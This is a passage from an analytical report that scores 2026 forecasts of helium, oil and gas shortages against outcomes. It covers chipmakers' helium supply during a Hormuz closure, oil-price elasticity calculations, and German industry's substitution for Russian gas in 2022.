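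Kara also forecast that buyers of low-priority consumer chips were highly likely to wait more than 52 weeks for delivery in the third quarter. A shortage of finished AI accelerators was likely within three to twelve months, Kara argued, because Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, also named helium that month as an overlooked bottleneck, according to *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June* (Zafar, 2026).

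### What happened to prices and chip output

The spot price of helium had doubled by 21 March. But spot sales normally make up only about 2 percent of the market, and most users felt the shortage through their contracts. Messer raised its price to one American university by about 14 percent early in the war. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, announced increases averaging more than 30 percent from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

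Chipmakers paid the higher prices for helium. Scotten Jones, who models chip manufacturing costs, told Quiroz (2026) that a doubled or quadrupled price would hardly matter to them and that only a rise of ten or a hundred times would be a big problem. GlobalFoundries, a contract chipmaker, expected to lose about half a percentage point of profit margin in each remaining quarter of 2026.

They also changed suppliers within months. Taiwan had been the most exposed, getting nearly 88 percent of its rare gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). By mid-July, the three big Asian chipmaking economies outside China (Taiwan, South Korea and Japan) were each getting more of their helium and other noble gases from the United States than from anywhere else, according to customs data in *US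 becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). Air Products, another gas company, drew on its storage cavern in Texas to keep serving customers.

Meanwhile, Russia imposed temporary export controls in April, and China announced a temporary export ban on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, interpreted the ban as a sign that Beijing did not expect the risk to ease quickly. The ban probably took little helium off the world market, because Chinese companies can make about 1.2 million cubic metres of ultra-pure helium a year, less than 1 percent of world supply. However, traders may also have been re-exporting imported gas.

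Recycling helped some plants, but analysts disagree about how many. Corbett said that chip plants were not recapturing their helium because it had always been cheap enough to release into the air. However, Hutcheson writes in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update* that TSMC recovers 80 to 90 percent of the helium it uses. Corbett may have been describing the typical plant. A plant that recovers 80 percent buys only a fifth of the helium it uses, so even a severe cut in deliveries reduces its output very little.

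The chip plants kept running. Ten weeks into the war, Hutcheson found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production. On 25 June Petroni and Orru wrote that the feared crunch "never materialized", and the European chipmakers Infineon and STMicroelectronics reported no effect on output. On 31 July, well after Kara's 60-day stocks should have run out, Wang (2026) reported in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* that Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had so far avoided broad disruption. Low stocks stop a factory only if new deliveries are also too small, and by then American helium was arriving.

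Smaller losses would not count as "broad". The Swiss company VAT, which makes components for chip equipment, said in March that the shortage was already affecting its production. Marketplace reported in November that Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, buys helium from three suppliers and that one of them had restricted its allocation. No chipmaker has announced a plant closure for lack of helium. Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St Louis, told Marketplace that she had not heard of any either, but she knows the helium market as a user of laboratory magnets and has no special knowledge of chip plants.

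### Who went without

Suppliers rank customers by what they use helium for, so most of the loss in a shortage falls on lower-priority users. In a news report quoted on the link blog skybrian, Kornbluth expected MRI scanners and rockets to get all the helium they needed, chipmakers to get about 95 percent, and welding, diving and party balloons to face deeper cuts.

Suppose that chipmakers use 25 percent of the world's helium and that the uses served in full take another 25 percent, which is a guess. If the net loss is 15 percent, the chipmakers' 5 percent cut absorbs only 1.25 points, and the other half of the market has to absorb the remaining 13.75, a cut of 27.5 percent. If the net loss is 24 percent, that half's cut is about 45 percent. This is nearer to the 50 percent cut that suppliers told some customers to expect that spring, but their warning may reflect only the first months, when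 containers were in the wrong places.

Research laboratories, which use about 10 percent of the world's helium, were among the users hurt by the shortage. Physics Today's *Helium users brace as shortages begin* (2026) reports that Linde told a biomedical imaging centre at Massachusetts General Hospital that it could not supply any liquid helium for the time being. The centre would have to shut down a magnet for scanning rodents if it found no other source. By June Linde described itself as largely insulated from the disruption, which could be true of its total deliveries even if its low-priority customers were still short of helium. In Japan, laboratories without equipment to reliquefy helium increasingly had to switch off their instruments. UConn Health, which had just bought a second-hand magnet that needed about 2,000 litres to cool down, found another supplier at twice the price.

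UConn's experience shows that helium supply depends on ability to pay as well as priority. Andrei Quinn-Barabanov of Moody's said chipmakers got through the shortage mainly because their profit margins let them outbid nearly every other user. Kornbluth emphasised the suppliers' priority ranking. Chipmakers do well under either explanation, but hospitals might be outbid and still do well under a ranking. Many universities had installed recycling equipment after earlier shortages, and in April a number of researchers told Physics Today that they were not yet having trouble.

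Kara also reported that makers of large hard drives were hurt, because their sealed drives are filled with helium, and that prices rose 20 to 50 percent. But drive prices had already risen an average of 46 percent between September 2025 and the spring, and Western Digital had sold out its 2026 production. AI data centres were buying the drives, so helium's share of the increase cannot be separated.

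### The position in December 2026

Qatar's LNG exports are still below normal. In September, Qatar extended its force majeure on LNG into November and early December (The National, *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply*, 2026). By 10 November, loadings had recovered to around half of pre-war levels (gCaptain, *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels*, 2026), and exports for the month were projected to reach 3.3 million tonnes (Rahman, *Qatar LNG exports hit highest level since war began*, 2026).

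If helium output fell in proportion to LNG output, the world would lose about 15 percent of its previous supply. That would cancel out the surplus on Kornbluth's figures and leave a net loss of about 8 percent on Lichtenberg's. Helium exports could be lower than this implies, because helium is shipped in containers and the LNG tankers that have passed through the strait with their tracking systems off cannot carry it. The US Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials in October.

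| Forecast | What it claimed | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix, March | Almost no chance of being affected | Held for output, failed for cost, since it paid premiums for US helium |
| Johnson, March | Chipmakers might slow or stop production | Too vague to score |
| Hutcheson, March | Little effect on chip sales in 2026 | Held so far, with the year's final figures to come |
| Kornbluth, spring | Net loss of about 15 percent, with chipmakers served early | Net loss unmeasured; the second part held |
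| Kara, June | Waits of over 52 weeks for consumer chips in the third quarter | Cannot be tied to helium, since memory was already scarce |
| Kara, June | A shortage of AI accelerators within 3 to 12 months | Untested until June 2027 |

Helium in 2026 is provisionally at level 2, because suppliers rationed and laboratories lost out while chipmakers kept producing. The trigger claim held, but the claim about net loss failed wherever forecasters assumed users would lose Qatar's full 30 percent. The claim that chip plants would stop has also failed so far. Claims about duration can't be tested yet, because QatarEnergy's chief executive spoke of three to five years of disruption while the company repairs its LNG plants. Reaching level 3 would now probably take a second failure, most likely in the United States, which mines more helium than any other country and has become the main supplier to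 the Asian chipmakers that used to depend on Qatar.

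## Price, demand and rerouting: oil from 1973 to 2026

When crude oil runs short, its price on the world market rises until enough buyers cut back, whereas gas companies rationed helium in 2026 by ranking their customers. Most predictions of an oil crisis are therefore price predictions, such as the $200 a barrel that several forecasters mentioned in the spring of 2026.

### Shocks and scares before 2026

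Past oil shocks gave pessimists some grounds for their predictions. Arab producers cut their exports in 1973, a revolution disrupted Iran's in 1979, and Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. *What the closure of the Strait of Hormuz means for the global economy* (Kilian, Plante and Richter, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 2026) estimates that the world lost just over 6 percent of its oil supply in 1973 and again in 1990, and about 4 percent in 1979. In 2025 dollars, a barrel of US crude cost about $28 before the 1973 embargo and roughly $160 at its peak in 1980, according to the Chicago Fed's *The Aftermath of the 2026 Oil Shock* (2026). The United States was in recession during part of each episode, although the 1990 recession began in July, before the invasion.

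The 1979 shock is the most worrying precedent for a forecaster. The world lost 4 percent of its oil supply, and within a year the real price had risen by almost 120 percent. Kilian and colleagues attribute the rise more to fear of a major disruption than to the shortfall itself. The loss in 2026 was about three times as large. If the price had risen in the same proportion to the loss, Brent would have passed $300, so a forecast of $200 was not absurd.

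Forecasts that did not start from a shock have done worse. In 1998 the oil industry veterans Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère predicted in Scientific American that output of conventional oil would begin to fall within about ten years. They were partly right, because conventional output has grown little since the mid-2000s, but shale drillers raised US crude production from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to more than 13 million. In May 2008 analysts at Goldman Sachs said a price of $150 to $200 a barrel was increasingly likely within two years. US crude reached $147 that July but was below $40 by December, after the financial crisis had cut demand. Neither forecast belongs in the count, because the first was about depletion and the second was not tied to a particular shock.

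In the summer of 2022, JPMorgan's analysts wrote that oil could reach $380 a barrel if Russia responded to a planned Western price cap by cutting its output by 5 million barrels a day. *Debunking the Latest Oil Price Myths* (Brooks, 2026) describes this forecast as completely wrong and as industry lobbying in disguise. Robin Brooks, an economist at the Brookings Institution, became the best-known critic of the $200 forecasts, but he is too harsh here. The price cap went ahead, but Russia never cut its output by that much, so the forecast is untested.

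### From lost barrels to a price

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1 percent. For oil it is small in the short run, because people who pay more for petrol still have the same car and the same journey to work. Brooks cites estimates of 0.14 and 0.18 and works with 0.15, so a 10 percent price rise would cut use by 1.5 percent. Turned round, the definition gives the price rise that removes a given amount of demand:

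price rise = net loss ÷ elasticity.

On 19 March 2026, with Brent at about $110, Brooks's *How high will oil prices go?* used this rule to argue that the price would not rise much further. He assumed that half of the 20 million barrels a day that normally left the Gulf would stay lost. The world uses about 100 million, so the loss was 10 percent, and 10 ÷ 0.15 gives a price rise of 67 percent, from $70 before the war to $117. A US blockade of Iran would remove about 2 million barrels more, and 12 ÷ 0.15 gives a rise of 80 percent, to roughly $125. In September 2026, his *Will Oil Prices Spike Again?* still gave $125 as his peak estimate.

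The table applies the rule to other losses and elasticities. The last column replaces Brooks's straight line with a curve, which is explained below.

| Net loss | Elasticity 0.10 | Elasticity 0.15 | Elasticity 0.20 | Elasticity 0.15, on a curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $140 | $117 | $105 | $141 |
| 12 percent | $154 | $126 | $112 | $164 |
| 20 percent | $210 | $163 | $140 | $310 |

On a straight-line estimate, the price reaches $200 only with the headline share of 20 percent and the lowest elasticity. JPMorgan's figure of $380 required a more extreme assumption. Brent cost about $110 when the bank published it, so a 5 percent loss of supply would have had to raise the price by 245 percent, which implies an elasticity of 0.02.

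But the straight line is only an approximation for small changes. If each further 1 percent rise in price removes 0.15 percent of the remaining demand, the effects compound, and a 12 percent loss multiplies the price by 0.88 to the power of −1/0.15, or 2.3. The same elasticity then gives $164. So Brooks's $125 depended on his choice of formula as well as the research he cited.

Krugman, a Nobel-winning economist, made a similar calculation in *The Oil Crisis is About to Get Physical*, with more alarming results. He considered supply losses of 8, 12 and 16 percent, elasticities from 0.1 to 0.2 and a starting price of $65, and warned that the price could reach $200 or more. With a straight demand line, even his worst case comes to only $169, so he probably used a curve. He also thought that pre-war cargoes still at sea had hidden the shortage, and that prices would have to rise once the last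 of them arrived.

The Dallas Fed economists estimated a lower price for a larger loss. In their model of the world economy, companies store oil and form expectations about how long the closure will last. In their March article, they assumed the whole 20 percent would disappear. West Texas Intermediate (WTI), the US benchmark, would average $98 in the second quarter, up from $60. It would reach $115 in the third quarter if the closure lasted two quarters, and $132 in the fourth if it lasted three. Brooks's rule would have given an immediate price of $140 for the same loss.

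In a working paper of 6 April, *The Impact of the 2026 Iran War on U.S. Inflation*, Kilian, Plante and colleagues (2026) estimated that oil would peak at $110, $132 or $167 if the strait closed for one, two or three quarters. Later that month, in *Implications of the Iran war for U.S. inflation*, Kilian, Plante and colleagues (2026) cut the assumed supply loss to 15 percent because some oil was reaching ports outside the Gulf, and the peaks fell to $94, $104 and $115. The economists described all these figures as scenarios and declined to predict how long the strait would stay closed.

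### The strait closes, opens and closes again

The war began on 28 February 2026, and the strait was effectively closed within days. Shipowners first had to rearrange their insurance, and then attacks on tankers kept them away. Storage tanks in the Gulf filled up, so Iraq and Kuwait started shutting their wells in early March. Iran let its own tankers through until 13 April, when the United States began a blockade of Iran.

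Traffic resumed after the memorandum of 17 June, and the United States lifted the blockade the next day. By 24 June Brent had fallen to $73.74, according to AsiaOne's *Brent settles at lowest since before start of Iran war* (2026). The truce soon broke down. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) August *Oil Market Report* (2026) records that the strait effectively closed again in early July, and the United States reimposed its blockade on 14 July. On 10 September an attack damaged the East-West pipeline, which carries Saudi crude to the Red Sea. Saudi Arabia expected to restore the pipeline to half its capacity within days. Brooks's *Denouement to the Latest Oil Price Scare* (2026) describes how the US Navy was by then escorting convoys of tankers out of the Gulf.

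World oil supply fell by 12.8 million barrels a day between February and April, to 95.1 million, according to the IEA's May report. That net loss of about 12 percent was smaller than the strait's usual share of world supply, around 20 percent. In October the strait carried 11.8 million barrels a day, still well below its usual 20 million, but the Gulf producers' total exports had recovered to 18.4 million, 26 percent below their pre-war level. Waters's *IEA suggests oil market is straightening out* takes both October figures from the agency's November report.

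### What filled the gap

In May, Brooks and his colleague Ben Harris drew up an accounting of crude oil, excluding refined products. Brookings' *The timing of the impending crude crisis* (2026) separates the adjustments that could continue indefinitely from those that would run out.

| Crude oil | Million barrels a day | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|
| Flow through the strait before the war | 15.0 | |
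| Still getting through after 13 April | 1.5 | While the blockade continued |
| Extra flow through Saudi and Emirati pipelines | 5.7 | Indefinitely |
| Surplus that the world was already producing | 0.7 | Indefinitely |
| Emergency reserves | 2.5 | Until 9 July |
| Russian oil waiting in tankers at sea | 1.6 | Until the end of April |
| Iranian oil waiting in tankers at sea | 1.3 | Until the end of May |

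On these figures, the unfilled gap was only 1.7 million barrels a day in late April but would grow to 3.3 million in May, 4.6 million in June and 7.1 million from mid-July.

The emergency reserves belong to governments. IEA members must hold 90 days' worth of imports, under a rule that dates from the aftermath of the 1973 embargo. On 11 March the members began their largest release, of more than 400 million barrels, of which 301 million were crude. Spread over four months, the crude is about 2.5 million barrels a day. Members had not used everything by the autumn, and another 71 million barrels, including 15 million of diesel, will reach the market by the end of February 2027, according to BNN Bloomberg's *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026).

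Pipelines replaced more of the lost oil than the reserves did, but they were exposed to attack. In March, Kilian and colleagues expected Saudi Arabia to redirect about 4 million barrels a day to the Red Sea, but noted that the port there was within range of missiles from both Iran and Yemen. The September attack showed that their concern was justified.

Importers also found other sellers. South Korea's purchases of Saudi crude collapsed in April, and its refiners bought Canadian oil instead. They paid more, but the country's total imports barely fell (Brooks 2026, *Requiem for $200 Oil*). The United States greatly increased its crude exports. Rerouting spreads the shortage from the countries that normally buy from the Gulf to everyone who can be outbid, without adding to the world's oil supply.

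Japan cut its crude imports in April to 57 percent below their 2025 average, and China cut its imports to 24 percent below, according to *China did NOT cap global oil prices* (Brooks, 2026). China imported 84 million fewer barrels that month and Japan 41 million fewer, which together left about 4 million barrels a day for other buyers. Both countries had large stockpiles to fall back on.

Lower consumption covered the rest of the shortfall. Petrochemical makers and airlines cut back first. World demand in May was 5.8 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier, which was probably the low point, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA revises down 2026 oil demand forecast* (2026). The fall averaged 5 million barrels a day in the second quarter and 3.8 million in the third, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026).

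### Why the price stayed below $150

Brooks argues that the price never needed to go above $125 because demand is about as elastic as academics had estimated. He rejects two other explanations, that the world drew down its oil stocks and that traders kept expecting peace.

World oil supply from March to September 2026 averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier. Demand averaged about 4.4 million lower in the second and third quarters. Stocks fell by about 2.4 million barrels a day over the same seven months, according to the World Bank's *Depleted inventories leave oil markets exposed to further supply disruptions*. The remaining 1.2 million is probably oil that producers had been adding to storage in 2025. By this rough accounting, consumers absorbed a little over half of the loss and stocks close to a third.

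Brooks's elasticity holds up fairly well. Brent for prompt delivery averaged about $103 in the second quarter, 47 percent above $70, while oil use fell by 5 million barrels a day from about 104 million. That implies an elasticity of 0.10 with a straight demand line and 0.13 with a constant-elasticity curve. Demand would also have grown without the war, and adding the 0.86 million barrels a day of growth that the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2025) had forecast for 2026 raises the estimates to 0.12 and 0.15. These are probably a little high, because some users went without fuel they could not get at any price.

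But Brooks's price assumed that demand would have to fall by 12 percent, and it fell by only 5 or 6. If consumers had also had to cut their use by the 2.7 million barrels a day that came out of stocks between March and July, the same elasticities would have put the second-quarter average at roughly $120 to $130. Scaling up the highest futures settlement, $118, in the same way gives about $145. Stocks therefore probably kept the peak below Brooks's ceiling, but $200 would not have been justified even without them.

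In his reply on stocks, Brooks mainly addresses analysts who credited China with steadying the market by using its inventories. He argues that Japan cut its imports more steeply, so China was only short of oil like everyone else. He is probably right that China wasn't trying to steady the market, but a barrel it doesn't buy lowers the price by the same amount whatever the reason. Elsewhere he gives stocks more credit. In a May article he counted them among three forces holding the price down, and in September he wrote that stockpiles had allowed China and Japan to import less in the worst months.

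The third force in that article was a widespread belief that the strait would soon reopen. By June, Brooks had dropped this explanation, arguing that no peace talks took place in March and the price still failed to stay above $125. But traders can expect a short war without any talks, as the EIA did in its April forecast. Brooks himself wrote on 19 March that it was increasingly possible that President Trump would back down.

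Prices also moved in ways that the physical loss cannot explain. The average price for prompt delivery fell from $117 in April to $107 in May, while the gap in the Brookings ledger roughly doubled. Gulf exports peaked for the summer at the start of July, at about 20 million barrels a day, some 5 million fewer than before the war. Brooks's rule implies a price of about $92 for that loss, but Brent had closed at $73.74 a week earlier, in the first days of the truce.

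In October the rule's estimate was too low rather than too high. With exports 6.5 million barrels a day below normal, the rule gives about $99, but Brent was at $117 on the 23rd. *What’s Priced into Brent at $117?* (Brooks, 2026) attributes the difference to a risk premium, the extra that buyers paid in case the fighting resumed. A week earlier, *How the US Can Get Oil Prices Down* (Brooks, 2026) had put this premium at $20 or more a barrel. Brooks thought Gulf supply was almost back to normal, but the IEA's figures show it was not, so part of what he called a risk premium was the effect of a real shortage. On 2 November the futures price fell by $10 as hopes of a settlement grew, though *What to Make of the Latest Fall in Oil Prices* (Brooks, 2026) explains that some of the fall came from a change of contract.

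If fear could add $20 to the price in October, optimism could have taken off a similar amount in the spring. The most plausible account combines all three explanations. With ordinary elasticity, a net loss of 12 percent made $200 unlikely, and stocks and optimism then pulled the price well below what the loss alone would have required. Forecasters can look up elasticities and, to some extent, stocks, but they can only guess at optimism.

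### What the crisis cost

Crude prices understate what users paid, because most users buy refined fuels. Gulf refineries normally export diesel and jet fuel, and neither had a pipeline to the Red Sea as large as the one for crude. Attacks on Russian refineries reduced supply further. In July refineries worldwide processed nearly 5 million barrels a day less than a year earlier. Diesel exports from Russia, the Middle East and Asia were down by the equivalent of 20 percent of all seaborne diesel trade, and their jet fuel exports were down by the equivalent of 34 percent of seaborne jet fuel trade. In mid-November, when Brent was about 37 percent above $70, diesel in Europe still cost 77 percent more than before the war, according to IEA figures reported by Yicai, a Chinese business news service.

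Poorer importers had less protection. Researchers at FREE Policy Briefs compared countries by their oil inventories, net imports and the amount of oil their economies use. They found that India was by far the most vulnerable of the larger economies, largely because it has little storage. China was less exposed, and Europe was the least exposed. Saudi Arabia could even gain, because it could sell the oil it had diverted to its western ports at high prices. When Korean refiners outbid others for Canadian crude, some buyer elsewhere had to do without, but that buyer can't be identified from world averages.

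The United States suffered much less than it would have in the past. In *U.S. economy less vulnerable to geopolitical oil price shocks*, Kilian, Plante and Richter simulated the loss of 15 percent of world oil for one quarter in the economies of 1980 and today. In the 1980 simulation, annualised US growth fell by 5.6 percentage points. In the current one, it fell by 0.3 points, and growth in the rest of the world fell by 1.7 points.

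Two changes explain most of the difference. Americans spent nearly 8 percent of national income on oil in 1980 and about 3 percent in 2024, and the country has gone from a large net importer to a small net exporter. Restoring only the old spending share would increase today's loss from 0.3 points to 0.7, restoring only the old imports would increase it to 1.3, and restoring both would increase it to 5.1. The effects multiply because a country that spends heavily on oil can offset a price rise only if it also sells oil.

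The Chicago Fed's model predicts larger losses. In its mildest scenario the shock takes 0.8 percentage points off US growth in 2026, mainly because companies invest less, and in its worst it takes off 1.7. US output is about 0.4 percent lower in the first quarter alone, whereas the Dallas figure of 0.3 points at an annual rate amounts to less than 0.1 percent. The Chicago economists also compared 2026 with what actually followed the Iranian revolution and found the earlier shock five to six times as damaging, while the Dallas experiment gives a factor of nearly twenty. Both models show less damage in 2026 than in the earlier shock, but how much less vulnerable the world economy has become is less certain, especially outside the United States.

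### How the forecasts fared

The $125 ceiling held for futures, which settled below it all year, but not for the spot price, which was $144 in April and $136 in early October. Brooks considers futures the better measure because far more of them are traded, and he points out that the spot price soon fell back both times. Refiners who needed a cargo during those spikes still had to pay the spot price.

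| Forecast | Price and condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, 2022 | $380 if Russia cut output by 5 million barrels a day | Untested |
| Wood Mackenzie, March 2026 | Over $150 within weeks | Failed, though the spot price came within $6 |
| Macquarie, March | $200 if the war lasted until June with the strait shut | Failed on price, although the strait stayed largely shut until mid-June |
| Brooks, March | A peak of about $125 with half of Gulf exports lost and Iran blockaded | Held for futures, failed for spot |
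| Krugman, spring | Possibly $200 or more | Too vague to score |
| Kilian and colleagues, March and April | WTI peaking at $94 to $110 if the closure lasted one quarter | Held, with longer closures untested |
| Brookings, May | Nearly $150 once temporary supplies ran out, if the strait stayed shut | Untested, because the strait partly reopened in June |
| Wood Mackenzie, May | Almost $200 and a recession if the strait stayed shut all year | Untested |

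The Dallas scenarios were the most accurate, since inflation-adjusted WTI mostly stayed between $90 and $110 until the memorandum and was close to its pre-war level by late June. In two of the three publications, though, the economists got roughly the right price after assuming a 20 percent loss, which was too large.

The Brookings price forecast depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Its figures are consistent with dividing the missing 7.1 million barrels a day by the 45 million that countries trade, a loss of 16 percent. With an elasticity of 0.15, that loss implies a price of about $145. Dividing instead by the 100 million barrels that the world uses each day, as Brooks's March post does, gives a loss of 7 percent and a price of $103. Either denominator could be right, because domestic users in oil-producing countries may or may not pay the world price.

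Oil in 2026 was level 2 for the world economy. Unlike helium, which gas companies rationed, oil was rationed mostly by price. Airlines, petrochemical plants and poorer importers cut back while most industry kept going. Refining alone would be level 3, because it lost output for months, but the prominent forecasts were about the price and the wider economy. The trigger claim held, and the closure lasted longer than many had assumed. The net loss claim failed wherever forecasters counted the full 20 percent as lost. Claims of a worldwide halt were conditional or too vague to score.

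These grades are provisional because attacks on shipping have not stopped. Brent settled at $95.43 on 2 December, according to AsiaOne's *Oil extends rally as mounting attacks on Gulf shipping raise supply concerns* (2026). The IEA expects supply to exceed demand by 1.7 million barrels a day in the fourth quarter, and stocks rose by 52 million barrels in October. At that pace, it would take most of a year to replace the roughly 500 million barrels the world drew down between March and September. A second long closure before then would start with lower stocks than the first.

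## Substitution in factories: German gas in 2022

When the price of an input rises, buyers use less of it, but a factory needs a substitute to maintain its output. In the spring of 2022, Germans publicly debated whether their factories could replace natural gas. About 55 percent of the country's gas came from Russia by pipeline, and Germany had no terminal for unloading liquefied gas from tankers. Industrialists forecast a collapse if the Russian gas stopped, while a group of economists forecast an ordinary recession. Russian deliveries had stopped by the end of August.

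### What industry expected

On 31 March Martin Brudermüller, chief executive of the chemical company BASF, asked in a newspaper interview, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" He warned of the worst crisis since the Second World War and said that replacing Russian gas would take four to five years, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Siemens and BASF warn Russian gas supply cuts would cause severe damage*. Christian Bruch, chief executive of Siemens Energy, said that a glassmaking plant, for example, cannot be saved once it goes cold. DW reported that in the worst case BASF would have to close all or part of its main site, at Ludwigshafen.

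Christian Kullmann, president of the chemical industry's association, feared "a heart attack for the German economy". In Clean Energy Wire's *German economy faces "severe crisis" in case of Russian gas supply halt*, he said that 90 percent of production processes need chemicals, so the country would come to a standstill without his industry.

Others estimated the damage, and *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) later collected their figures. The IMK, a think tank financed by trade unions, expected a loss of 6 percent of GDP. The economist Tom Krebs estimated up to 12 percent in a study for the trade union federation, and the consultancy Prognos estimated 12.7 percent in work for a business association. The Bundesbank, which was not working for an interest group, estimated 5.1 percent. Michael Hüther, who heads a think tank financed by industry, warned of 2.5 to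 3 million more unemployed.

Some of these forecasters had an interest in keeping the gas flowing. According to Fortune (2022), BASF owned most of Wintershall Dea, an oil and gas producer that operated in Russia and had helped finance the Nord Stream pipelines. That interest does not make the forecasts wrong, but BASF's managers told investors on 29 April that they could cut gas use by up to half without stopping production. Tarek Hassan, an economist who compared German executives' public warnings with their calls to investors, found the calls more balanced.

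### Thirty percent less gas

Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) had already published a rebuttal, *What if?*, on 7 March. They estimated that an immediate stop to Russian energy imports would reduce Germany's GDP by 0.5 to 3 percent. They expected extra LNG to cut the gas shortfall from 55 percent of use to 50, and power stations switching to coal to cut it by almost 20 points more. Other users would have to manage with about 30 percent less gas.

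The damage then depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent. At an elasticity of 0.1, if gas becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to labour and machinery, firms use about 1 percent less gas per unit of labour and machinery. At zero, firms don't replace any gas, however expensive it gets.

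The simplest calculation treats Germany as a single factory. Gas accounts for 1 percent of its costs, and the quantity of everything else stays the same. If gas falls by 30 percent and σ is the elasticity, output as a share of its old level is

[0.01 × 0.7^((σ − 1)/σ) + 0.99]^(σ/(σ − 1)).

With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.1, a 30 percent cut in gas reduces output by 2.3 percent. The inner exponent is −9, so the bracket is 0.01 × 0.7^−9 + 0.99 = 1.238, and 1.238^(−1/9) is 0.977. With σ = 0.04, the inner exponent is −24, the bracket is about 53, and the loss is 15.3 percent. With σ = 0, output falls by 30 percent, the same percentage as gas.

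| Elasticity of substitution | Output loss, gas cut by 30 percent | Share of national income then spent on gas | Output loss, gas cut by 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 percent | 100 percent | 20 percent |
| 0.04 | 15.3 percent | 98 percent | 4.6 percent |
| 0.1 | 2.3 percent | 20 percent | 0.7 percent |

Bachmann and his co-authors used 0.1 and rounded the result up to 3 percent to allow for effects they had left out. Their low estimate, a loss of 0.2 to 0.3 percent, came from a more detailed model of trade between industries and countries. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that relying on such models was irresponsible.

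Geerolf (2022), in *The "Baqaee-Farhi Approach" and a Russian Gas Embargo*, objected that nobody knows the elasticity well enough to choose a row. Published estimates for gas average 0.18, but a quarter of them are 0.05 or lower, and an elasticity that low would mean a loss of at least 11.3 percent. He read this as a 25 percent chance of such a loss, which goes too far because estimates also differ through errors in the studies. But he was right that a very low elasticity can be almost as bad as an elasticity of zero.

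The spending column, which follows from the same formula, is a reason to doubt the lowest elasticities. At 0.04, the price of gas would have to rise more than 7,000-fold, and Germans would spend nearly all their income on it. Customers would give up products that take a lot of gas to make long before that. Even at 0.1, the price would have to rise 35-fold, and Geerolf found it unbelievable that this would reduce GDP by only 2.3 percent. He thought the model understated the loss because companies shut down when energy prices soar and stop using their other inputs too.

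### Why one stopped plant need not stop the next

Kullmann's standstill requires every link in a supply chain to fail. Without gas there is no glass, without glass no bottles, without bottles no medicine, and hospitals suffer. If nobody along the chain can replace anything, a 30 percent loss of gas becomes a 30 percent loss of hospital care. But if each stage can make up for half of what it loses, glass output falls by 15 percent, bottles by 7.5, medicine by 3.75 and hospital care by less than 2.

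A company can also buy a gas-intensive product elsewhere instead of replacing the gas used to make it. BASF cut its output of ammonia, a gas-intensive ingredient of fertiliser, at Ludwigshafen and used ammonia from its American plants and other suppliers. The ammonia plant's customers did not lose production. About 300 products account for some 90 percent of German industry's gas use, according to a study that Moll and colleagues cite, and most of them are heavily traded internationally.

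For this reason an engineer can be right that a furnace needs gas but wrong about how much the economy depends on it. The elasticity is higher for a whole country than for a single process, because buyers switch between processes, firms and countries. It also rises with time. Würth, a screw maker, needed up to a year to convert some of its ovens to electricity. Where buyers have no other source and no time to redesign, as carmakers found with chips in 2021, a shortage does cut production.

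### How Germany closed the gap

Russia cut the flow through Nord Stream 1 to 40 percent in June 2022 and to about 20 percent in July, and stopped it on 31 August. Four weeks later explosions destroyed the pipeline. From July to March, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41 percent of its usual consumption. Other countries supplied an extra 33 percent, so the net loss was about 8 percent. But Germans used 20 percent less than usual, largely because they also put an extra 10 percent into storage. Before the war the Russian company Gazprom had kept some of the storage sites it controlled in Germany almost empty.

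Norway provided about half of the extra gas. Most of the rest was LNG, which came mainly through Dutch, Belgian and French ports. Germany's own new terminals, the first of which opened on 17 December, added only about 3 percent of usual consumption. James Hamilton, an economist known for his work on oil shocks, thought neighbouring countries helped most. Germany had been re-exporting much of its Russian gas to them, and its exports fell along with its imports. Gas demand across the European Union fell by 18 percent.

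Industry cut its gas use by 26 percent and households by 17 percent. Power stations saved only about 2 percent, although the March study had assumed large savings there. Faults in French nuclear reactors and a drought that reduced hydropower left Europe short of other electricity. The study also greatly underestimated imports.

Many factories found replacements for gas that industry leaders had thought impossible. Of the glassmakers Wiegand and Schott, the first planned to heat its melting tanks with fuel oil and the second stocked up on propane. Both examples are among 36 cases that Moll gathered to illustrate substitution. Because of how they were chosen, and because some were only plans, the cases are limited evidence of how common substitution was, and the totals for industry are better evidence.

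### Weather, tankers and subsidies

Most of Germany's gas saving in 2022 had causes other than the mild winter, which many people credited. Moll and colleagues calculated that the country used 142 terawatt-hours (TWh) less gas that year than it would have at normal temperatures. Their definition of normal already included a warming trend, and weather beyond that trend accounted for 18 TWh, or under 13 percent of the saving. Comparing 2022 with the average of the previous decade instead, by the same method, gives about 31 TWh, or a fifth.

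Luck with LNG is harder to rule out. Europe imported 470 TWh more of it than usual between July and March, at very high prices. Moll and his co-authors conclude that Germany had more bad luck than good, citing a fire at an American export plant that removed over 100 TWh. But China bought about 240 TWh (16 million tonnes) less LNG in 2022 than in 2021. If that was mainly because its economy was slow to recover from Covid, Europe was luckier than they think. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the slow recovery from China's response to high prices.

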